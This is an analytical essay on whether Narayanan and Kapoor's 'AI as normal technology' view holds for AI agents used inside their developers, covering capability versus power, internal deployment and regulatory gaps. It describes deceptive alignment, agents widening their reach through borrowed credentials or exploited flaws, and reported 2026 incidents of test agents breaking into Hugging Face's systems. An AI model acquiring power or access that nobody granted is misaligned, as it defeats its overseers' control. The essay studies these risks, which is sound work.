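# Capability and power in the AI-as-normal-technology view, applied to AI systems used inside their developers

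## The AI-as-normal-technology view and AI systems used inside their developers

"AI as normal technology" is a view of AI's future that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in an essay of the same name, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that can transform an economy but takes decades to do it and stays under human control in the meantime.

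Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor earned his doctorate at Princeton and is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor. Before the essay, they wrote a book together, *AI Snake Oil*, about dubious and harmful uses of AI. Ezra Klein introduced the essay as "extremely influential" when he interviewed Narayanan in October for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

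Much of "AI as Normal Technology" concerns hospitals, factories, roads and labour markets. But AI companies also use their own systems to write software and run experiments, often before selling them. The essay's reasoning does not obviously apply to that use.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

"AI is normal technology" is meant as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool. The prediction is of a median outcome, with no probabilities attached. "Normal" does not mean dull, though Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word had misled some readers. They said "AI as Technology" would have been the better title if it had conveyed the point.

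In the AI-as-normal-technology view, change is slow because it happens in several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Firms build products on the method, people adopt the products, and organisations eventually reorganise to use them well. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up the first stage without speeding up the last. The view cites the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners gained little if they only replaced steam with electricity. The benefits hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers.

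Headline figures on AI use can mislead for the same reason. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. The essay gives the example of a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool's inputs turned out to include whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

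Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI with methods engineers already know, without relying on the AI's own judgement or having a person approve every action. A person asked to approve everything soon does so without checking. Engineers can audit a system before use, monitor it afterwards, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold. They can also apply least privilege, the security rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage such control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth paying for, and they think regulation can fill the gaps.

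A year later, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* separated two arguments that readers had tended to treat as one. Slow adoption supports the forecast about jobs, but it doesn't stop a criminal with a capable model, who has no organisation to reform before doing harm. Against misuse, the paper relies on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The distinction also matters for AI developers. A company can use its own model without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it, so slow diffusion offers little reassurance about that use, and the case for reassurance depends mostly on the argument about control.

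Narayanan and Kapoor summarized that argument in their guide, saying that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan later added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to a machine-learning conference. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. He takes the possibility seriously but says he is not losing sleep over it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit that will, among other things, try to measure how close recursive self-improvement is.

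### The view they oppose

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote against what they call the superintelligence view. That view comes partly from the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design machines better than itself and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The first half of his prediction no longer sounds far-fetched. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), AI laboratories are close to automating their own research cycle.

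The worry about control is that a system good enough at planning will seek money, computers and influence, because these help with almost any goal. In the stock example, a machine told to make paperclips takes the order literally, gathers resources to make more of them, and eventually consumes what people need to live. Once it has gathered enough, nobody can take the resources back. Testing may not reveal the danger, because a capable system could behave well during tests and change its conduct later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developer or user intends. On this view, if no one can keep a vastly capable system away from power for long, the priority is to align it, and there may be only one chance to do so.

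Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they think people can prevent capability from turning into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that organisations already do this in practice. "Long before a system would be granted access to consequential decisions", it would have to prove itself on less important ones, and a system that interpreted its goal as literally as the paperclip maker would fail early. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception as an important engineering problem, and one that advances in AI also make easier to detect.

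Much here depends on testing AI systems before giving them access, and on a person or institution being able to refuse that access after the tests.

### An agent at work inside its developer

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system for real work, whether or not the public can also use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, use the phrase more narrowly, for systems that only the developer can use. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. They also apply the worry about superintelligence to internal use. A system that hides its aims could gain access and resources while its unsuspecting developer uses it to automate research. This scenario is hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge how little outsiders know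 about internal use.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. A program gives the model a task, the model responds with a command, and the program runs the command and returns the result. The loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The command might open a file, run a test or send a message. Agents do much of their work in a source-code repository, a shared store of a company's programs and the history of changes to them. A credential, such as a password or a long string of characters that one program sends to another, proves to a computer that a request comes from someone entitled to make it.

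A computing cluster is a large group of computers that work together on the same job. At AI companies, clusters often have thousands of specialised chips. A training run is a job on a cluster that gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, until the model does better at its task. Small experimental runs take hours and big ones take months. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a program can run and fail without affecting anything outside it. Agents often start in a sandbox, but developers tend to give them some outside access because an agent that cannot reach the repository or the cluster is not very useful.

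Work of this kind is recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents on laptops like people at any other technology firm. Then they began copying short snippets of code from chatbots. By 2025 and 2026, agents were writing and editing code on their own, sometimes entire files. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a coding model that had helped engineer itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI says that many of its researchers and engineers describe their job as fundamentally different from what it had been two months before.

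The following working day is an illustration and does not record events at any particular company.

At nine, an engineer asks an agent why the program that feeds text into training runs has slowed down. The agent copies the repository into its sandbox, finds the fault, rewrites forty lines, runs the tests and proposes the change. A colleague skims it and approves it. At eleven, a researcher asks which mixture of training data works best. The agent has a credential for the cluster, so it starts thirty small training runs, restarts two that crash and cancels five that look unpromising. By four it has scored the rest and written half a page recommending one mixture. The researcher, who has a meeting at a quarter past, reads the half page, finds it sensible and chooses the mixture for the next large model.

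Around six in the evening, an engineer asks an AI agent to find out overnight why some runs keep failing. The agent can't open the storage system that holds the records it needs. Getting a credential limited to that system would require a form and a day's wait, so the engineer pastes in his own.

Nothing goes wrong in this story, and a person agreed to every step that widened the agent's access. Yet by evening the agent has changed the code for future models, spent the company's money on computing, and discarded five experiments that no one looked at. It also holds an engineer's personal credential, which gives it far more access than the night's job requires.

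In his keynote, published in full in his and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that agents can for now combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being deployed where the stakes are high. He based this partly on his team's measurements, which showed that over about two years of model releases, accuracy had risen sharply while reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, had gained only five or ten percentage points. The agent in the illustration is general-purpose and largely automated. Whether its work is high-stakes depends on how serious one thinks the consequences of a change to the next model could be.

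### Whether that access is power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to decide how much access AI gets, through regulators, professions, customers and cautious employers, as systems earn it. But a developer can itself give a new model extensive access before anyone outside has seen it, and outsiders may have to infer this from traces. The programmer Simon Willison found one such trace in an OpenAI chart of daily AI spending by its researchers. The median rose from close to zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, climbing steeply from late July. Willison (2026) guessed that the climb began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. He may be wrong, but members of the public can do little more than guess.

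At first sight, such access seems to be power in the essay's sense, because an agent that rewrites a company's software is modifying its environment. Soon after the essay came out, Narayanan said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that power belongs to the system together with its surroundings, and "that environment is something that we control" (Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). Inside a developer, "we" means the staff of one company, many of them in a hurry, and the environment includes the machinery that produces the next model.

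If employees gave an AI system its access, that could still support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because employees can also revoke the access without first solving alignment. Problems arise if employees grant access faster than they check how the system uses it, or if the system gains influence over the rules meant to confine it.

AI systems used inside their developers can have three kinds of access. Code access lets a system read and change its developer's software. Credentials let it act on other machines and services, often in a person's name. Research authority is influence over the choice of experiments, the judging of results and the training of the next model, and it is harder to see on a list of permissions. It will matter more if developers succeed in automating AI research with agents. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan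 and Kapoor identify this as developers' goal, but they do not think agents can do it yet. Here, "granted power" means power that a system has because people decided to give it access, autonomy or resources. The term is a reconstruction of Narayanan and Kapoor's position, and they do not define it themselves.

Judging whether the three forms of access fit that description requires exact definitions of the essay's notions of capability and power, and a clear answer on whether a model used inside its developer counts as deployed. The discussion then covers the three forms and the incidents of 2026, including the OpenAI–Hugging Face case in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. These incidents raise the question of whether a system took power that nobody had given it. The discussion then examines the assumption behind the whole case for control,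 that the limits on an internal system lie outside it.

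## What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by capability and power

In their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They write that power is what matters when people try to work out AI's effects, and that intelligence is "not the property at stake". They don't define capability, but they do say that new research methods improve what AI systems can do on various tasks. In this report, "capability" therefore means what a system can do on a task when somebody gives it the task and the means to act.

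Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence has no clear meaning when comparing species, let alone a single scale, so they see little use in the familiar chart that ranks animals, people and future AI along one line. They also think that even a good measure of intelligence would track the wrong thing, because humanity's power comes from its technology. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, who lacked the tools and accumulated knowledge to warm the planet.

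Narayanan and Kapoor do not always use the two terms consistently. A few lines after defining power, they write that modern humans have "the capability to alter the planet and its climate", which is power by their own definition. This does not undermine their argument, but anyone who wants to know whether a coding agent has power, and where that power came from, has to distinguish between the terms.

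### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps. Rising capability may give AI systems more and more power, and that power may lead to a loss of human control. Since they expect capability to keep rising, they see only two ways to intervene. People can stop capable systems from becoming powerful, or stop powerful systems from acting against human interests.

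People who hold the superintelligence view rely on alignment to keep an AI system's power from leading to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own view the exact opposite. They doubt that alignment can be relied on for this, and want to keep capable AI systems from gaining power. They only want to prevent power "significant enough to pose catastrophic risks", so their approach still allows agents that book travel or rewrite a program.

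*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate in May 2025 between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, locates the core of the disagreement in this diagram. In its reading, the superintelligence camp believes either that more capable models are practically the same thing as more powerful ones, or that they are bound to become more powerful. The difference matters because people may be able to stop capability from leading to power only if the two are distinct. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first belief through their definitions of the terms and the second with an explanation of how organisations adopt technology.

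Narayanan and Kapoor leave "loss of control" undefined. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three outcomes the term could describe: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is probably closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean.

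Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent, and asks whether people must then lose theirs. He finds that they would not necessarily. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and her patients gain too. Much depends on whether the AI systems have goals that extend over long periods and large parts of the world, and on whether force would serve those goals better than trade. The most radical kinds of disempowerment would also require extremely strong AI systems. AI systems could therefore gain power without people losing control, so it is a little too simple to frame the choice as one between blocking power and solving alignment.

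### The argument in four steps

Narayanan and Kapoor have not set out their case as a numbered argument. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. An AI system can cause a loss of control, or comparable harm, only if it has power.
2. Capability alone does not give a system power.
3. A system's power comes from people's decisions about its access, autonomy and resources.
4. People can keep those decisions restrictive while capability grows.

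If all four claims are true, people can keep control of an AI system, whatever its aims, by preventing its capability from giving it power.

Narayanan and Kapoor only imply the premise that harm requires power, by claiming that power is what is at stake. The premise has to be about harm that the AI system itself does. When a criminal uses a chatbot's advice to write a fraudulent email, the power that matters is mostly the criminal's, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat that risk separately, as misuse.

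The claim that capability alone gives no power is much closer to their text. They say they are unpacking intelligence into two distinct concepts, and the diagram makes sense only if a system can have one without the other. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a post with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, about Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system. A footnote describes the "scaffold" around a model as the code, prompts and tools that let it act autonomously, remember things and interact with its environment. On this account, a model is not an agent until someone builds a scaffold for it.

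Narayanan and Kapoor never claim that all of an AI system's power comes from people's decisions to grant it access, autonomy and resources. That premise is mostly a reconstruction from scattered parts of their essay. In their discussion of paperclips, organisations grant access to systems that have earned it. In a later passage on policy, they warn against "superintelligence in the sense of power", which they say would consist of increasing autonomy, organisational ability, access to resources "and the like". In their guide, they place only "many of the limits" on AI's power outside the systems, and they add that the limits "should be" external, which is a recommendation. When explaining their diagram, they also write of systems "acquiring" power, which could include taking it as well as being given it.

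That passage on policy comes close to describing an AI developer in 2026. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise safety measures that concentrate AI in few hands. Their examples include "AI organizations", large groups of agents that stay under the developer's control and run in parallel with ordinary organisations instead of joining them. Another example is giving AI systems more access to context, resources and sensitive data so that they can make better safety decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such choices could create the power that the measures are meant to guard against. They were not writing about a company's use of agents for its own research, but the warning seems to apply there too.

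Narayanan and Kapoor argue for restricting an AI system's access only until the system has been shown to be reliable. They expect access to widen as systems demonstrate reliability, and they call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". If that is right, an AI system's power will follow its demonstrated reliability, and a sudden jump in capability will not bring a jump in power.

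### A model with no outputs and a script with administrator rights

Capability and power are different things. Suppose a company trains a model that could outthink any living mathematician, and runs it on a sealed computer with no screen, network connection or other way to send anything out. The model has enormous capability but almost no power, so it can't hurt anyone, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts.

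Nobody would pay to run a machine whose answers no one could read. It could not earn money or help with research, and its owners could not find out how capable it was. Once even one person can read its answers, it can change whatever that person is willing to change on its advice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict in the essay that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they say that control becomes much easier if they are right. But an engineer who asks for a program and then runs it does not need to be persuaded, because as far as she can tell, she is not acting against her interests. If the program does something she failed to notice, the model has modified its environment through her, using only text.

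In the opposite case, a ten-line script deletes temporary files from a company's computing cluster every night. Its author never worked out which narrower rights it needed, so it runs with administrator rights, and the machines will carry out any command it issues. One day somebody renames a folder, and that night the script deletes six months of training data.

The script has almost no capability but does a great deal of damage. Judging it only by its intelligence would have missed the danger, so this example too supports Narayanan and Kapoor's choice to focus on power instead. It also supports their preferred remedy, least privilege, which would have prevented the loss without any improvement to the script.

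Yet hardly anyone would say that the company had lost control. An administrator restores the data from a backup and corrects the script within hours. The script does not look for the backups or restart itself under another name. Although its rights permitted it to do anything on the cluster, its ten lines could do only one thing. A capable agent with the same rights could do many different things, in whatever order worked best, and could change its approach when an administrator intervened.

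Together the cases suggest that access limits how much power a system can have, and that capability determines how close the system gets to that limit. A model that can only approve or reject expense claims can do nothing else, however capable it is. The limit is hard to identify for a model that writes programs for other people to run. A system's permissions are the actions that the access rules let it take directly. Its reach is everything it can bring about by using those permissions, including through other programs and people. The two are nearly the same for the expenses model. A coding agent's reach may extend far beyond its permissions, and the gap grows with the agent's skill.

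This complicates the claim that people can keep access restrictive while capability grows. Leaving permissions unchanged may not be enough, because a more capable model can do more with them. Suppose one year's model reads a company's code and finds the bug it was asked about. The next year's model, with the same permissions, might also find a flaw that would let it into another system. To keep its models' power from growing, the company would have to tighten access as they improved or make the rest of its environment harder to exploit.

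In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose hardening critical infrastructure and improving cybersecurity to protect against misaligned AI as well as criminals. If power is the ability to modify one's environment, these measures reduce an AI system's power by making its environment harder to modify, even if its permissions stay the same. The people who limit an AI system's power may therefore not be the people who granted it. For example, a bank that fixes a security flaw reduces the power of every agent that might have exploited it, including agents the bank doesn't know about.

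### Ability in the philosophers' sense

The definition of power depends on the word "ability", which philosophers have found hard to define. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, the political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes "ability", what people could do in suitable circumstances, from "ableness", what they can do in their actual circumstances. A surgeon stranded on an island without instruments still has the ability to remove an appendix, but not the ableness.

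Philosophers of action make much the same distinction between general and specific abilities. A good tennis player whose racket is at home has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because he can't serve here and now.

In these terms, capability is a general ability. A test measures it by supplying the task, the tools and a setting free of interference. Power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense is closer to ableness, since it depends on where the system is and what is available to it. The sealed model has a great deal of ability but no ableness, and a scaffold mostly serves to turn ability into ableness.

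Bales, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses "power" differently, to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money is his standard example, and general-purpose technologies also count. He calls this a form of power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, and contrasts it with power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't.

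The script has considerable power under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, because it can wreck six months of work, but very little under the definition Bales uses, because deleting files from a cluster is useless for nearly every goal. The administrator rights would be valuable to an agent that could exploit them, but the script can't do that.

The two definitions also differ on whether capability counts as power. Skill at planning and programming helps with almost any goal, so on Bales's definition a good deal of capability is already power. The link from capability to power, which Narayanan and Kapoor hope to break, would then hold partly by definition, and access controls could not break that part. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by defining power as the ability to modify the environment, but their definition makes the premise about harm nearly empty. Harming something means modifying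 it, so a system obviously must be able to modify its environment before it can do harm. The argument then depends mainly on the premises about where power comes from and whether people can limit how much of it a system gets.

Bales's definition helps explain why a system might seek power, which Narayanan and Kapoor's does not. If power is whatever serves many goals, then systems with very different goals have a reason to want it. Bales does not fully accept this argument, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. He says that systems that do seek power might succeed because of their numbers, their capability and the great deal of power people will already have given them. In his account, granted power can therefore help systems get acquired power, the kind that nobody decided to give them.

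### Whose power, and over what period

Narayanan and Kapoor first present power as a property of humanity. One diagram in their essay shows technology increasing humanity's power over the ages, and they write beside it that people are powerful because technology extends their capabilities. In the next diagram, the one with the two arrows, power belongs to AI systems, and they don't comment on the change.

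Counting machines' power as part of humanity's does little harm while people remain in control, because a tool's power is also its owner's. An agent that can rewrite a company's software, for example, makes the company more powerful. But this measure of humanity's power would not fall if the machines stopped taking instructions. Judging whether people have lost control requires knowing which changes can still be prevented or undone, and by whom. When an AI company uses a system internally, the people able to do this may be only its own staff, rather than humanity as a whole.

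The definition also doesn't include a time period. The tennis player can't serve within the next minute, but he can serve this afternoon, because he needs only half an hour to go home for his racket. Power, too, has to be defined over a particular period.

In the illustration of a developer's working day, whether the agent had power over the storage system's records at six in the evening depends on the period considered. It had none if the period is the next minute, but it had some if the period is the whole evening, because an engineer lent it his credential. A more capable agent could have more ways to gain such power. It might ask more convincingly, find a credential that somebody had left in a file, or exploit a flaw in the storage system.

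If "ability" covers only what a system can do immediately, then capability alone plainly gives no power, but the claim is less reassuring because a system with little power now may have a lot within days. If "ability" also includes whatever the system could go on to obtain, then any system with some access gains power as its capability rises, and a list of its current permissions will understate its power. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to intend the short-term sense, because they describe the step from capability to power as a system acquiring something it did not have. Their list of controls includes defences against such acquisition. But their account of adoption deals almost entirely with power that people grant to systems, and the containment failures of 2026 raise the question of how much it leaves out.

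### The objection that "power" hides intelligence

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think that replacing the concept of intelligence with that of power obscures the subject.

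The favourite reply of Alexander and his colleagues is that intelligence, like size, can often be compared even though it has no single scale. They borrow the analogy from a mock-serious 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. A snake may be forty feet long and six inches wide, it is unclear whether height, weight or volume should settle the comparison, and a person standing on a train is arguably larger than the train. All this is true, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein may have no answer, but Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who refused to say so would make poor predictions about both.

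The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why ability should stop near the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast political events meaningfully better than trained people, because chance limits how well anyone can forecast. The AI Futures Project accepts that there is some limit but questions why it should be at the level of the best human forecasters. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified amateurs who beat them, and later still, teams and weighted averages of forecasts beat the best individuals. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the current record for the limit.

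Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this in advance, under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology". They argue that AI is one of the tools people use, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them. They deny that AI is more intelligent than such people in any useful sense. When a task requires more speed than people have, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in control of the whole.

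The strength of this reply depends on who ends up making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person paired with a machine can do little better than defer to it, but they expected few real tasks to be like chess in this way. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) later admit that they gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are across tasks, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. That mistake matters because breaking into systems is one of the more direct ways to turn capability into power.

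It is less clear that the dispute over the word "intelligence" matters. Alexander and his colleagues say they are unsure how much it does, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree to discuss dangerously capable systems under another name. If capability can rise indefinitely, the four-step argument has to work for a system as far above people as Mozart was above the shrew, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The objection does have some force against treating capability as a list of separate tasks. Such a list would omit a general ability to get around obstacles, which is the part of capability that does most to turn a little access into a lot. This is also why the AI Futures Project values control mainly early on, while AI remains near the human level, and doubts that control can last without alignment.

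### What the September 2026 essay changed

Kapoor and Narayanan call the essay, which is more than 13,000 words long, their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original. They wrote it after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their summary of the argument gives no new definition of capability or power. They still think companies will do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment.

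Narayanan and Kapoor once forecast that people would sensibly limit the power they give AI, but they now largely set out conditions for this to happen. In 2025 they described caution as a regular feature of how organisations adopt technology, supported by market forces. They now write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they don't consider control of AI agents a solved problem. They expect people to keep control of more capable agents only if there is adequate investment in new methods, in usable tools and in organisations that will adopt them. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

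Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they paid too little attention to the risks that arise while a company is still developing and evaluating a model. They had argued that AI's risks arise at deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

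## Whether use inside the developer counts as deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it. How this applies to a company that uses its own model depends on whether that use is deployment. If it is, the claim covers the company as it would any other deployer, such as a hospital or bank. If the use is part of development, the claim seems to imply that it is safe, even when the model edits code with an engineer's credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor define several related terms but not "deployment", so the answer has to come from how they use the word and what they think of similar cases.

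### Evidence that internal use is deployment

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define adoption as "the decision by an individual (or team or firm) to use a technology". The definition does not require the user to be a customer or a different firm from the maker. An AI company that gives its engineers a coding agent has therefore adopted the agent, and it is hard to see how the company could do so without deploying it.

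Narayanan and Kapoor contrast deployment with invention, which they define as the development of new AI methods. Their remark that risks arise "primarily" from deployment comes in a passage about how fast those methods improve. Their point is that a better method does little good or harm until somebody uses what it produces. "Development" in this sense means progress in research and doesn't include everything that happens in a developer's offices. When they restated the thesis in their guide five months later, they left out "primarily", which makes the contrast look sharper than it was in the original argument.

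It is unclear how far their warning about "AI organizations", the large groups of agents that a developer runs in parallel with ordinary organisations, applies to use inside a developer. They list such groups, along with stopping outside firms from adapting a model, among five examples of nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They would rather see agents working within existing organisations, and an agent that fixes bugs for a team of engineers who read its changes arguably does that. The warning fits an automated research department better, where agents hand work to each other and the staff mostly see results.

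The passage still counts against treating use inside a developer as safe. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against choices that a developer can make before it has any customers, so by their own account power can build up before release.

The most direct evidence is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk that Narayanan and Kapoor signed in November 2025 with three authors of *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini drafted it after participants in a workshop found no strong disagreements about the next few years. In the sixth point, the signatories agree that people should treat "every AI system as possibly misaligned" and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They make no exception for systems that a company keeps to itself. In the seventh, they agree that current AIs should not have "autonomous control over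 critical systems", and their examples of extreme cases include data centres and tech companies, which most likely covers AI developers and the data centres they use.

The two points leave open how much power would be too much, and an agent that starts thirty small training runs at a researcher's request has far less power than one that autonomously controls a data centre. The seventh point covers only current systems. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* signatories, without Narayanan and Kapoor, allow that it may make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. Still, the signatories' objection to an AI running a tech company implies that a company's internal use of AI can be harmful.

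### Evidence that it belongs to development

Most of the essay is about products used outside the companies that develop them, such as self-driving cars, medical software and a chatbot that New York City offered to businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor often credit outsiders with keeping such products safe. For example, the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. A coding agent needs no licence to edit its developer's training code, so a regulator can't stop it by revoking one.

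"AI as Normal Technology" also covers AI's role in AI research, as part of its discussion of speed limits on methods. It predicts that automation of AI development will increase gradually and considers whether this will make methods improve faster. It doesn't discuss what the systems doing the research should be allowed to access or change.

"AI as Normal Technology" supports regulators' "emphasis on AI use over development", with exceptions such as transparency requirements. Its list of the levels at which somebody could control an AI system, from governments down to end users, has separate entries for model developers and deployers, as if the two were always different parties.

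### What each reading costs

The first reading, that internal use counts as deployment, is stronger. It is based on a definition Narayanan and Kapoor wrote and a statement they signed, whereas the case for putting internal use under development depends mostly on which examples they chose and where in the essay they discuss a subject. The first reading also makes more sense because an agent that can delete a training run can do so before its developer starts selling it.

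But if internal use is deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor's view is somewhat less reassuring. In the guide, they describe a long chain of causes between a rise in capability and its effects on society. This gives individuals, institutions and policymakers many chances to step in, so, they write, "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". Inside a developer the chain can be very short, because staff can start using a model on the day it finishes training, or earlier.

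Use inside the developer also merges most of the levels of control that Narayanan and Kapoor list. An AI company using its own coding agent is the model developer, the application developer, the deployer and the end user, which leaves only governments outside the firm. Narayanan and Kapoor want control to sit at the lowest level possible, as part of a strategy to prevent the concentration of power. Control at the lowest level spreads power when that level is a thousand hospitals, but not when one firm occupies every level below government.

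Treating internal use as only development creates a bigger problem for "AI as Normal Technology". The paper's claim that risks arise at deployment would then be false, because an agent with an engineer's credential can do damage whether or not anyone outside can buy it. Calling any system deployed once it does damage would make the claim true by definition, but useless for deciding what to watch. If internal use counts as deployment, the paper's existing recommendations can at least be applied to it, since a rule about what agents may do inside a developer would be a rule about use, which is the kind the paper recommends.

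### Where other researchers draw the line

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". They adapted this definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts that lists internal deployment as one form of deployment. By their definition, deployment begins when the system becomes available, even if nobody has given it a task yet.

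*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) puts the start of deployment slightly later. It also refers to making a system available, but adds that the system must be "functioning, performing tasks, and generating value" inside the company. Under this definition, a tool that engineers are still building counts as development.

Both definitions contain the word "exclusively". Taken literally, this means internal deployment ends on the day the company releases the model to the public, even though the same engineers go on using the same agent with the same credentials. The word makes sense if the worry is about systems that outsiders can't examine, and companies do have models internally before the public gets them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites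 a May 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. But the release date matters very little to what power a system has.

Kwon and Casper then find three gaps across four sets of rules: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US Senate bill.

It is often unclear whether rules cover a system that stays inside the company. The Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, for example, defines deploying a system as releasing it "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deployment without compliance would not cover a system that never leaves.

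Another gap comes from rules that assume a product doesn't change after its assessment. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. By March it may be a very different system, but if the company judged each change to be minor, the rules may not have required a new assessment.

The last gap is in what regulators know. They can learn about a released model from customers, journalists and academics, but they can't ask for documents about an internal model they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

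Kwon and Casper worked from the texts of the rules and describe no company that has exploited the gaps. But continuous change is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's view whatever the law requires. They expect organisations to widen a system's access as it proves reliable. If the system and its access both change a little every day, the organisation may never compare the two. A model can go from being an experiment to something the company depends on without any moment that people would call deployment.

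Among other remedies, Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure. They admit that regulators would largely have to take the company's word on these points. A limit on the computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check but wouldn't track the risk as closely.

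### Internal use in the law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. There, "deploy" means to make a frontier model available "to a third party", so a company's own use of its model is never deployment. (A frontier model is a general-purpose one whose training took more than 10^26 operations.)

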